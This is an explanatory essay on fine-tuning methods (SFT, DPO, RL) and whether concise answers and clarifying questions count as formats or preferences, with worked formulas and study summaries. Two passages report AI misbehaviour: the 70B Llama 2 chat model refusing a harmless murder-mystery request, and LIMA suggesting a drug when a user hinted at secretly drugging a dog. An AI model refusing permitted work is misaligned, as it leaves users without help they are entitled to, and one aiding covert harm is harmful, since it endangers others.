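# Format Learning and Preference Learning in Fine-Tuning: When Concise Answers and Clarifying Questions Need Preference Data

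## Demonstrations, preference pairs and rewards

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a very large collection of text, only to predict the next token. The model learns a great deal from this but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one such model continues a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, but then goes off topic into governors, senators and calendar entries. Fine-tuning is further training on selected data that turns such a model into an assistant.

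The data can be examples of good answers, pairs of answers with one marked as better, or scores for answers the model has written. Practitioners often say that examples teach format and pairs teach preferences. This rule affects what a developer pays for. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that judgements between answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, while Lambert warns that training on human feedback requires far more compute, data and time than imitation.

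Answering concisely and asking clarifying questions are awkward cases for the rule because each can be seen as either a format or a preference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard. The researchers told the people judging its answers that a helpful answer asks for clarification if the request is too confusing, and is not overly long or rambling. The trained model still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. The researchers had also told their labellers to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, so the prompts that most needed a clarifying question probably seldom reached the training data.

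### Two behaviours as training records

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. A 40-word answer might read:

> Bread firms after baking because its starch slowly recrystallises, which happens fastest a few degrees above freezing. A loaf is better kept at room temperature if you will finish it within days, and frozen if you won't.

A 150-word answer could start with the same two sentences, then explain what starch does in the oven, compare white bread with rye, describe how toasting temporarily softens a stale slice, and end by offering more help. It could all be true, but the user would have more to read.

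The other example is the request "How do I renew my licence?", which has several possible meanings. The assistant can guess, say by listing the steps for a British driving licence, or ask which licence the user means and in which country. Guessing saves the user a turn if the guess is right but produces a useless answer if it is wrong.

A developer can turn either case into any of three kinds of record. A demonstration is a prompt with one answer to imitate. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, the better one labeled "chosen" and the worse one labeled "rejected". A scored sample is a prompt with an answer the model wrote and a numerical score for that answer.

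| Record | Bread question | Licence request |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The prompt and the 40-word answer | The prompt and the question "Which licence, and in which country?" |
| Preference pair | The prompt, the 40-word answer as chosen, the 150-word answer as rejected | The prompt, the question as chosen, the guess as rejected |
| Scored sample | The prompt, a 90-word answer from the model, a score of 0.82 | The prompt, a guess from the model about driving licences, a score of 0 |

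The scoring rules here are invented. On the bread question, a correct answer gets 1 point minus 0.002 for every word, so the 40-word answer scores 0.92 and the 150-word answer scores 0.70. On the licence request, the scorer has a note that this user wants to renew a fishing licence, so the guess scores 0.

Someone has to supply the text of a demonstration. For a scored sample, the developer supplies only the prompt and the means of scoring, and the model in training writes the answer, which makes it on-policy. The answers in a preference pair can be supplied or on-policy. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the model samples both answers and people pick the better one. In OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a model instead writes one answer under an instruction to be outrageously friendly and the other under an instruction to be terse and without empathy.

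One pair from that guide concerns a customer whose gadget has not arrived. Both answers ask for the order number, but the chosen one uses nearly 50 words and several emojis, while the rejected one uses seven words. OpenAI built the pair to teach friendliness, but because it ranks the longer answer higher, it could also work against training a model to be concise.

OpenAI and Together AI, another company that sells fine-tuning, use a record layout that allows only one assistant message on each side of a preference pair. So the licence pair can hold the clarifying question, but not the user's reply or the better answer that the reply makes possible.

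### What each method optimises

In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to that answer given the prompt. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the demonstrations. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

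$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The loss adds up a penalty for each token in the example answers, and the penalty grows as the probability the model gave that token falls. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11. The 150-word answer about bread is not in the sum, so it can lose probability only as a side effect, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to one.

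Pairs need a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every answer to a prompt has a hidden score and that the difference between two scores fixes the odds of preferring one answer to the other. If the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ have the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, then

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. If the hidden scores for the bread answers were 0.92 and 0.70, as above, people would pick the shorter one about 55 per cent of the time. The formula needs to allow for disagreement because people don't always prefer the same answer. The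 labellers Ouyang and colleagues employed agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons.

A reward model is a second model that estimates these hidden scores. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

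which is small when the reward model scores chosen answers well above rejected ones. Only the gap enters the formula. Adding 10 to every score for a given prompt would change nothing, so a reward model trained in this way orders the answers to a prompt without fixing what counts as good enough. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields from 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, and afterwards shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

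Reinforcement learning (RL) then uses the scores. The model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective, to be made as large as possible, is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that developers usually take at the end of SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures this drift. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the frozen copy, averaged over the current model's answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.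 Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the model's answers within the range where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The score in the objective can come from a reward model, but it can also come from a program that counts words, a test that checks a sum, or another language model with a marking scheme.

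This objective has an exact solution, which shows what the penalty does:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model under the objective is the reference model with its answers reweighted by score, and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The two bread answers differ by 0.22 in score. Training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the short answer against the long one by about 9 at $\beta = 0.1$, but by only about 1.25 at $\beta = 1$. The formula describes only the optimum, which training may not reach. A model that asks a clarifying question once in ten thousand attempts will rarely produce one for the scorer to reward, so OpenAI advises against reinforcement learning for tasks where the model has no initial skill.

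Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by solving the last equation for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

They then put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The term with $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Let $g_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability has grown since the frozen copy. The loss is then

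$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The loss measures how much the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers have changed relative to the frozen copy, and it rewards the model for widening the gap between those changes in favour of the chosen answer. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. If training makes the 40-word answer three times as probable as before and the 150-word answer a third as probable, the odds between them shift by a factor of 9. At $\beta = 0.1$ this lowers the loss only to 0.59, so further change can still reduce it substantially. At $\beta = 1$ the same shift lowers the loss to 0.11, leaving little to gain from further change. A high $\beta$ therefore keeps the model near its earlier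 behaviour. OpenAI recommends starting with a value around 1, although the worked example in the same guide uses 0.1.

### Format and preference

In the working rule, a format is a property that every answer to a given kind of prompt should have and that an example can show in full. A preference is a ranking of acceptable answers, and it may change with the prompt or the user.

"Always answer in two sentences" is a format. Anyone can look at the short bread answer alone and see that it follows the rule, or at the long one and see that it breaks it. "Answer as briefly as the question allows" is a preference. The short answer is better for the bread question, but 40 words on what to check before signing a lease would leave out things the user needs. A demonstration of the 40-word bread answer fits both rules, so it doesn't show whether the length is fixed or suited to the question. Showing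 the difference would take many demonstrations, with short answers to small questions and longer answers to large ones.

Clarifying questions can also be either a format or a preference. A shop could require its assistant to ask for an order number before answering any question about a delivery, which is a format. It is a preference if the assistant asks only when a wrong guess is likely to cause more trouble than a question would, and a user in a hurry may weigh the risk and the interruption differently from a user filling in a tax return. Whether a developer is teaching a format or a preference therefore depends on the rule the answers are meant to follow, not on the name of the behaviour.

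### The working rule in practice

According to Lambert, whose version of the rule is close to the usual one, SFT teaches formatting and basic instruction following, preference training deals with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and reinforcement learning (RL) on verifiable rewards improves results in domains where a program can check the answer. *Fine-tuning and Alignment* (Heintz, 2026), a set of lecture slides from Linköping University, makes the same division, assigning formats and tasks to SFT, general answer quality and safety to preference training, and coding, mathematics and similar work to RL.

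The borders between these categories are less clear than the lists suggest. Lambert separates style, the manner of an answer, from format, its structure, and illustrates format with two replies to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence of advice, and the other has a title, numbered steps and a closing rule of thumb. The replies differ as clearly in length as in layout, and whether to answer the question with a sentence or a plan is a matter of preference under the definitions above.

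OpenAI has similar trouble classifying tone. Its June 2025 guide recommends SFT for customising "response structure or tone" and for producing a specific format, but it recommends DPO for subjective preferences such as tone and politeness. The guide demonstrates DPO with an invented company that wants upbeat language and a friendly sign-off from its support assistant. OpenAI calls this a good case for DPO because there is a preferred style but no objectively correct format. Yet the company wants that style in every answer, and one example can show it, so it is a format in the sense used here. The demonstration uses only DPO, so it does not show whether SFT on the friendly answers would have worked as well.

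Together AI bases the choice on the data a customer already has. It recommends DPO for ranked answers to the same prompt and SFT for a single target answer to each prompt. This is sensible advice for someone who has a dataset, but it does not help someone decide which dataset to collect. Both companies also recommend SFT on the preferred answers followed by DPO, although Together AI recommends this mainly for data far from what the model saw in its original training. A developer who follows that sequence needs to know whether DPO improves the behaviour in question beyond what SFT achieves.

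OpenAI says in its documentation that it is winding down its fine-tuning platform, and according to the timetable in *Deprecations*, existing customers cannot start new training jobs there from 6 January 2027. Developers who train models elsewhere still have to choose a method, and there are three competing views on which to use. The first is that demonstrations are enough, because a pretrained model can already write briefly and ask questions and only needs examples of the behaviour that is wanted. The second is that both behaviours need preference pairs, because a good answer alone does not show what is wrong with a slightly different one. The third is that a reward on the model's own answers is enough, so a developer who can score answers does not need preference pairs.

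## The case that demonstrations are enough

The argument that demonstrations are enough starts from the variety of pretraining text, which includes terse encyclopedia entries, rambling forum posts, and many dialogues in which one person asks what another means. If a model can already write in all these ways, fine-tuning only has to teach it which kind of text an assistant should write, and collecting preference pairs would add expense without any benefit.

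The best-known version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. They reasoned that if this is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

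### A thousand examples

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether demonstrations are enough by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta, on 1,000 of them, with no preference pairs and no reinforcement learning. Of these demonstrations, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing, and 50 from a collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200. They wanted varied prompts, with answers in the single style of a helpful assistant.

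Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models from April 2023 on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 per cent. The comparison with DaVinci003 is the most relevant to the choice of training method, but it doesn't isolate the method's effect because the two models also differed in their pretraining.

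In experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the quality of the answers, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised it by half a point on a six-point scale.

The strongest evidence that a few demonstrations can be enough comes from two small additions to LIMA's training data. An early version of the model often failed when a prompt prescribed the structure of the answer, so Zhou and colleagues added six examples with prescribed structures, one of them a product page with set headings. The model could then write a marketing plan under five headings chosen by the user, although the data contained no marketing plan. They also added 30 dialogues to a training set that had none. In ten test conversations, the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns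 to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, and the researchers concluded that it already had the ability. The samples are small, and the six structured examples were tested on only a few questions, but the effects are large.

LIMA's training data favored long answers, so its success in teaching a model to follow headings with six examples doesn't show that six, or even sixty, would teach it brevity. To match the style of a helpful assistant, the researchers discarded Stack Exchange answers shorter than 1,200 characters, a limit that would have excluded both of the bread answers, including the 150-word one. The demonstrated answers averaged about 685 tokens across all sources. One demonstration answers a request for "an interesting fact about geography" with a list of facts. In the 7-billion-parameter experiments, ChatGPT also graded the answers on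 a scale that favored length. The top three grades call for additional information, and the highest also calls for headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so a model that had learned to answer in two sentences would have lost marks.

### Which words change

If fine-tuning mostly selects a manner of answering, the predictions of a tuned model and its base model (the same model before fine-tuning) should differ mainly on words that convey manner. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this token by token. They had the tuned model write an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

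Over 1,000 prompts, the fine-tuned model's token was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "Remember", along with words typical of refusals. The two models differed most near the start of an answer and tended to agree on the tokens that carried facts.

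With so few words at stake, training might be unnecessary. Lin and colleagues left the base model's weights alone and put three examples and some general instructions into its prompt. They had rewritten the example answers in the manner of a chatbot, with an opening that restates the question, a list of detailed points where one suited the question, and a closing summary. Mistral 7B, prompted in this way, averaged 4.63 out of 5 from automated graders, against 4.44 for the version that its developer had fine-tuned on demonstrations. The researchers also tried examples with plain, basic answers. The results for Llama 2 7B show what happened to length:

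| Model and prompt | Average words per answer | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Depth (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 162 | 3.05 | 2.69 |
| Base model, plain examples | 87 | 3.32 | 2.67 |
| Base model, three restyled examples and instructions | 200 | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| Chat version, tuned with human feedback | 247 | 4.10 | 3.91 |

Plain examples nearly halved the average answer length without any training, which is direct evidence that a few examples can set how long a model's answers are. The restyled examples came with instructions, so the examples alone may not account for all of the rise to 200 words. The averages also don't show whether the model gave long answers to the prompts that needed them. Graders rated the short answers well below the restyled ones for helpfulness, but the scores don't show whether that was because the answers were too short or because they were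 plain.

The token counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because every comparison starts from text that the tuned model has already written. Given "Thank you for asking! The", a base model agrees with the tuned model about most of the remaining words, even though it might never have started the answer that way. In the bread example, a single token after the second sentence determines whether the model stops or goes on to discuss rye. That token is either the marker that ends the answer or the first word of the next sentence. A difference there counts as only one disagreement, but it determines whether the user gets 40 words or 150. Whether the reply is a clarifying question can likewise depend on its first word or two.

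*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) makes the same point with chess. A weak engine may play the same move as a strong one 95 per cent of the time, but working out which of its moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated. The paper does show one case where the change is simple, in which three handwritten rules were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions. But every answer should follow instructions, so instruction following counts as a format in the sense used here.

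### Errors of form and errors of reasoning

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) accepted the claim about format but disputed the claim about capabilities. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on school mathematics problems, and separately on questions that require linking two facts, using 100 examples, 1,000 examples or the full training set. Every demonstration followed the same layout, breaking the question into sub-questions, answering each, and then giving the final answer.

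To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers had GPT-4o check each model's wrong answers using separate prompts. They used one prompt to check only whether the answer followed the layout, telling GPT-4o to ignore correctness, and another to check only the reasoning. For mathematics problems, they used a third to check the arithmetic. Because the checks were independent, one answer could be counted under several kinds of error.

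Layout errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. The researchers also report that total errors correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with layout errors, but the difference is slight for mathematics ($r^2$ of 0.98 versus 0.93). The continued fall in reasoning errors after layout errors levelled off is better evidence than this correlation.

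The 100-example figure applies to a single layout that every demonstration repeated. For the linked-fact questions, GPT-4o was also told to mark any response that went straight to the final answer as a layout error, so a model that had learned to be brief would have failed the layout test.

Models need more examples to learn form when it varies with the prompt. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested models on IFEval, a benchmark whose prompts set explicit constraints that a program can check. Accuracy $P$ followed a curve of the form $P = aD^{1/b}$, where $D$ is the number of training examples. For Llama 3 8B trained on examples rich in such constraints, the fitted values are $a = 31.06$ and $b = 11.9$, which gives roughly 46 per cent at 100 examples, 55 per cent at 1,000 and 64 per cent at 5,000. LIMA's six examples are compatible with this, because most of the gain on such a curve comes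 early. Still, a model that had to read the prompt to know what form to use had much left to learn at 100 examples, and IFEval prompts at least state the constraint, whereas a question about bread doesn't state how long the answer should be.

The same paper casts doubt on using human or model preferences to measure what LIMA had learned. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5 per cent. But GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging instructions, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24 per cent of the time. On the linked-fact questions GPT-4o preferred the specialised copy, so the manner of an answer doesn't always determine the preference, but it may explain much of LIMA's success against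 larger products.

A defender of demonstrations can fairly reply that every improvement Raghavendra and colleagues found came from demonstrations, without preference pairs. Their results count against calling alignment superficial but, if anything, in favour of SFT. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning does not determine whether training brings out behaviour already within a model's reach or extends that reach, and that good enough demonstrations may teach behaviour the model would not have produced on its own. Demonstrations could therefore be enough to teach brevity and asking clarifying questions even if the superficial alignment hypothesis is false, though a developer might need many more of them.

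### What the output layer could not recover

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of a tuned model's advantage is superficial. The last step in a language model is a matrix that turns an internal summary of the text so far into a score for every possible next token. The researchers froze all of a base Llama 2 except this matrix, which they trained to reproduce the chat version's next-token probabilities. This training can change which words come out, but not the earlier layers, which combine information from across the prompt. They used the chat model's probabilities instead of ordinary fine-tuning on outside data so that the matrix would learn only from what the chat model had already learned.

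The altered matrix removed toxic and harmful answers as completely as the full chat model did. On average, it recovered 78 per cent of the chat model's gain on a test of factual answers, but only 58 per cent of the gain on school mathematics. One problem is to find the total price of three kinds of pastry bought by the dozen. The base model adds the three prices per dozen. With the new matrix, it sets up the problem correctly and gets the right subtotals of 204, 160 and 330 dollars, but adds them up to 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to reasoning and the integration of context.

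The output layer could probably encode a fixed style of answering. Detecting that "How do I renew my licence?" doesn't specify which licence seems closer to what the matrix could not recover, because the model has to combine the request with information about licences. This is only an inference, since the experiment included no ambiguous requests. The base model's earlier layers may already represent the ambiguity, and the output layer may simply not use it.

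Refusing is also right for some prompts and wrong for others, but the perfect safety scores don't show that a model learned when to refuse. The safety test consisted of harmful questions, so a model could score perfectly without being able to tell a harmful request from a harmless one that resembles it.

### The hypothesis measured in bits

Much of this dispute is about what "superficial", "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a length. A task $T$ consists of a distribution of prompts and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that can use the model and reaches an average score of at least $\delta$:

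$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The hypothesis is then that short programs can do many practical tasks well with a pretrained model but not without one.

The program may contain demonstrations to train on, a prompt, or a small set of additional weights. Its length includes the script and everything the script loads. The researchers compress any text using the model itself, so a demonstration to which the model already assigns high probability takes up few bits. With a program of 4,358 bits (less than 550 bytes), Olmo 3 32B scored 72.2 per cent on school mathematics, where none of the pretrained models had scored above 29.6 per cent unaided. The script made up more than half of those bits. Top scores on IFEval needed programs of over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

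The new definition partly answers the critics. Raghavendra and colleagues, and later Lambert, had objected that performance keeps rising with more data. The definition makes the target score $\delta$ explicit, so a short program can be enough to do a task fairly well even if doing it very well takes a longer one, and the rise in performance no longer contradicts the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Chen and colleagues that altering only the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and that nothing justifies restricting "superficial" to what one linear step can express. That seems fair as a point about the word, but the finding that the output layer could not fix the arithmetic still stands.

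The new version is also hard to refute. It sets no threshold for a short program or a good score, and the researchers say they see no principled way to choose one. No procedure can compute the shortest program in general, so experiments give only upper bounds on its length. Finding a short program supports the hypothesis, but failing to find one may only mean that the search missed it. Researchers can still test how the score rises with program length for a given model and task, which the 2023 wording did not allow.

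The definition favors neither demonstrations nor preference pairs, because it counts only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A developer could also end up with a short program by training a small set of weights on preference pairs. A low bit count shows that little information is missing from the pretrained model, but not whether demonstrations are a good way to supply it. And before anyone can measure the complexity of answering concisely, someone has to write a scoring rule that favors the short answer to the bread question but a longer one to the question about a lease. Much of the disagreement among the three views is about where that rule should come from.

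### Whether brevity and asking are formats

The argument from these studies is that models learn formats from a few examples, and brevity and asking clarifying questions are formats, so models will learn both from a few examples. The evidence for the first premise is good, at least for formats that stay the same. The second premise holds only for fixed rules such as "always answer in two sentences". A developer who wants such a rule should start with perhaps 100 demonstrations and no preference pairs.

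The case for demonstrations alone fails where the right length, or the need to ask a question, depends on the request. None of these studies measured whether a model was brief at the right moments or asked when it needed to, and LIMA's data gave it little chance to learn when to ask. Zhou and colleagues chose self-contained questions from Stack Exchange. In one of the demonstrations they wrote themselves, a user requests an email inviting friends to a book club, and the answer leaves blanks for the name and date, though it could have asked for them.

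LIMA's record on refusals is the closest thing to a test of timing, since refusals are also a departure from simply answering. Its training data included 13 somewhat malicious or toxic prompts, each with an answer that declined at least in part and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user hinted at secretly drugging a neighbour's barking dog, it suggested a drug. The 13 examples had taught the model how to refuse, but only partly when to do so. Preference training doesn't guarantee good timing either. Lin and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which was tuned with human feedback, declined to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

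A larger, better-chosen set of demonstrations might succeed where thirteen demonstrations failed. Suppose a developer collects 100 ambiguous requests and demonstrates a clarifying question for each. A model that always asks fits this data perfectly. The developer then adds 100 requests that leave nothing out, such as "How do I renew a British driving licence online?", each with a direct answer. If the model can't tell the two kinds of request apart, it now does best by asking half the time, which gives a loss of 0.69 per demonstration on the choice between asking and answering. Learning to tell them apart brings this loss close to zero. SFT on the mixed set therefore rewards learning when to ask, even though the set contains no rejected answers, and a similar mix of short and long answers would do the same for brevity. However, if the ambiguous requests all happened to be under eight words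 long and the others didn't, the model could reduce the loss just as far by learning to ask whenever a request was that short.

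## The case that comparisons are needed

Supporters of preference pairs argue that demonstrations don't show why someone chose a particular answer. For example, a model can fit its demonstrations by learning to ask a question whenever a request is under eight words long, without learning when a question is needed. Every answer has a length, a tone, a layout and some facts, and a demonstration doesn't mark which of these mattered. A pair narrows the possibilities, because whatever the two answers have in common can't be the reason one was preferred.

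### Judging and writing

Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, makes the case for comparisons in an online FAQ. Suppose two answers both explain gradient descent correctly, one in the two sentences the user asked for and the other in a page-long derivation. SFT can show the model the short answer, but a preference pair also shows that it is better than the long one. He thinks a rejected answer that is only slightly too long is especially useful because it shows roughly where the acceptable length ends. A rejected answer also gives the model something to avoid, which a demonstration can't do. Reviewers may also find it easier to pick the clearer of two explanations than to write an ideal one.

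The claim that judging is easier than writing also has a technical version. Training a reward model on pairs and then running reinforcement learning often gives better results than training directly on the same pairs, even though the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) favours explaining this by a generation–verification gap, meaning that for many tasks a model that recognises a good answer can be simpler than a model that writes one, and so easier to learn from the same data. The paper compared several explanations using a summarisation task and found the least evidence against this one, but that doesn't confirm it.

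If they are right, comparisons are worth collecting, but mainly for methods that learn to judge before they learn to write. DPO, which trains the writer directly on the pairs, would benefit less. Judging also looks only slightly easier than writing for concise answers and clarifying questions. Someone who finds the 150-word bread answer too long can make a demonstration by deleting everything after the second sentence, and "Which licence, and in which country?" takes a few seconds to write. The hard part is knowing how much the user wants to read or whether a question is worth the interruption, and a person needs to know that as much to judge a pair as to write an example.

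*Beyond “Just Style”*, in an appendix to Lambert's textbook, defends preference training against the charge that it only changes style. Lambert argues that style is closely tied to information and is a large part of what people value in a text. He compares two answers to "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" from models in the open Tülu 3 family. The model trained only with SFT writes four paragraphs of plain prose. The model also trained with DPO gives similar information but adds five numbered points, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. Preference pairs can therefore change the style of an answer a great deal, but here they made it longer, which Lambert attributes to the average taste of the people who label the data.

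### One training step on three answers

A small example shows what a pair adds to a demonstration. Suppose a model can give only three answers to the bread question: the concise one with probability 0.1, the verbose one with probability 0.6, and another, perhaps short and wrong, with probability 0.3. Each answer has a raw score, called a logit, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. Assume for now that training can change each logit independently.

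One SFT step on the concise answer moves each logit in proportion to the difference between its target (1 for the concise answer, 0 for the rest) and its current probability. With the answers in the order concise, verbose, other, the step is

$$\Delta z_{\text{SFT}} \;\propto\; (1,\,0,\,0) - (0.1,\,0.6,\,0.3) = (+0.9,\,-0.6,\,-0.3)$$

One DPO step that prefers the concise answer to the verbose one, starting from the reference model, is

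$$\Delta z_{\text{DPO}} \;\propto\; \beta\,(+0.5,\,-0.5,\,0)$$

The 0.5 is $\sigma(0)$, because the model and its frozen copy still agree. If both constants of proportionality and $\beta$ are 1, the probabilities change as follows:

| | Concise | Verbose | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| After one SFT step | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| After one DPO step | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

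The table shows that SFT lowers the probability of the verbose answer without training on it. It doesn't show that SFT learns faster, because the sizes of the two steps depend on settings that a developer chooses. The DPO step doesn't change the logit of the other answer, so that answer gains some of the probability the verbose one loses. If that other answer is short and wrong, training on the pair has made a wrong answer more likely.

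Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO's update is, on average, identical to SFT's when the chosen answer is a demonstration, the model writes the rejected answer, and a linear loss replaces DPO's logistic one. The three-answer model writes the verbose answer 60 per cent of the time, which gives a step of (+1, −1, 0), and the other answer 30 per cent of the time, which gives (+1, 0, −1). In the remaining 10 per cent it writes the concise answer, which is also the chosen one, so the step is zero. The average is (+0.9, −0.6, −0.3), the same as the SFT step.

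In this setting, SFT already compares the demonstration with whatever the model tends to write. A preference pair also lets developers choose a particular answer to push against, which matters most for rare faults. An answer with a probability of 0.001 gets a push of only −0.001 from SFT, but $-0.5\beta$ from a DPO pair that rejects it. SFT pushes hard against common faults, such as a model's habit of writing too much.

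### Answers that share parameters

Real networks produce answers token by token from one set of parameters rather than storing a separate logit for every answer, so a change that makes one answer more likely also affects answers that resemble it. The stronger argument for pairs depends on this effect.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, on the chosen answers from a dataset of human preferences between dialogue replies. They left the rejected answers out of training but tracked their probabilities. Both kinds of answer became more probable, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the chosen ones. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a penalty for rejected answers in the SFT loss. But in the three-answer example, SFT lowers the probabilities of the alternatives without such a penalty when the logits are independent,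 which suggests that the missing penalty is only part of the explanation. The model was also learning to write dialogue, which makes both good and bad replies more probable.

A model could become less likely to ramble even as the rejected answer's probability rises. The 150-word bread answer begins with the same two sentences as the 40-word one. Suppose SFT on the short answer makes those sentences five times as probable and raises the chance of stopping after them from 0.2 to 0.6. The short answer is now 15 times as probable as before. The chance of continuing has halved, from 0.8 to 0.4, but the long answer is still 2.5 times as probable as before, provided the rest of its text is as likely as it was. The more troubling part of Hong and colleagues' result is that the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers stayed close together, so SFT had done little to separate them.

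In DPO, by contrast, the probabilities of the bread pair's identical opening sentences cancel out of the loss. The loss then compares the probability of stopping after the second sentence with the probability of writing the other 110 words, so the pair literally marks where the answer should stop. But because the loss covers all 110 words, training can lower their joint probability by making the model less likely to mention rye, without making it more likely to stop.

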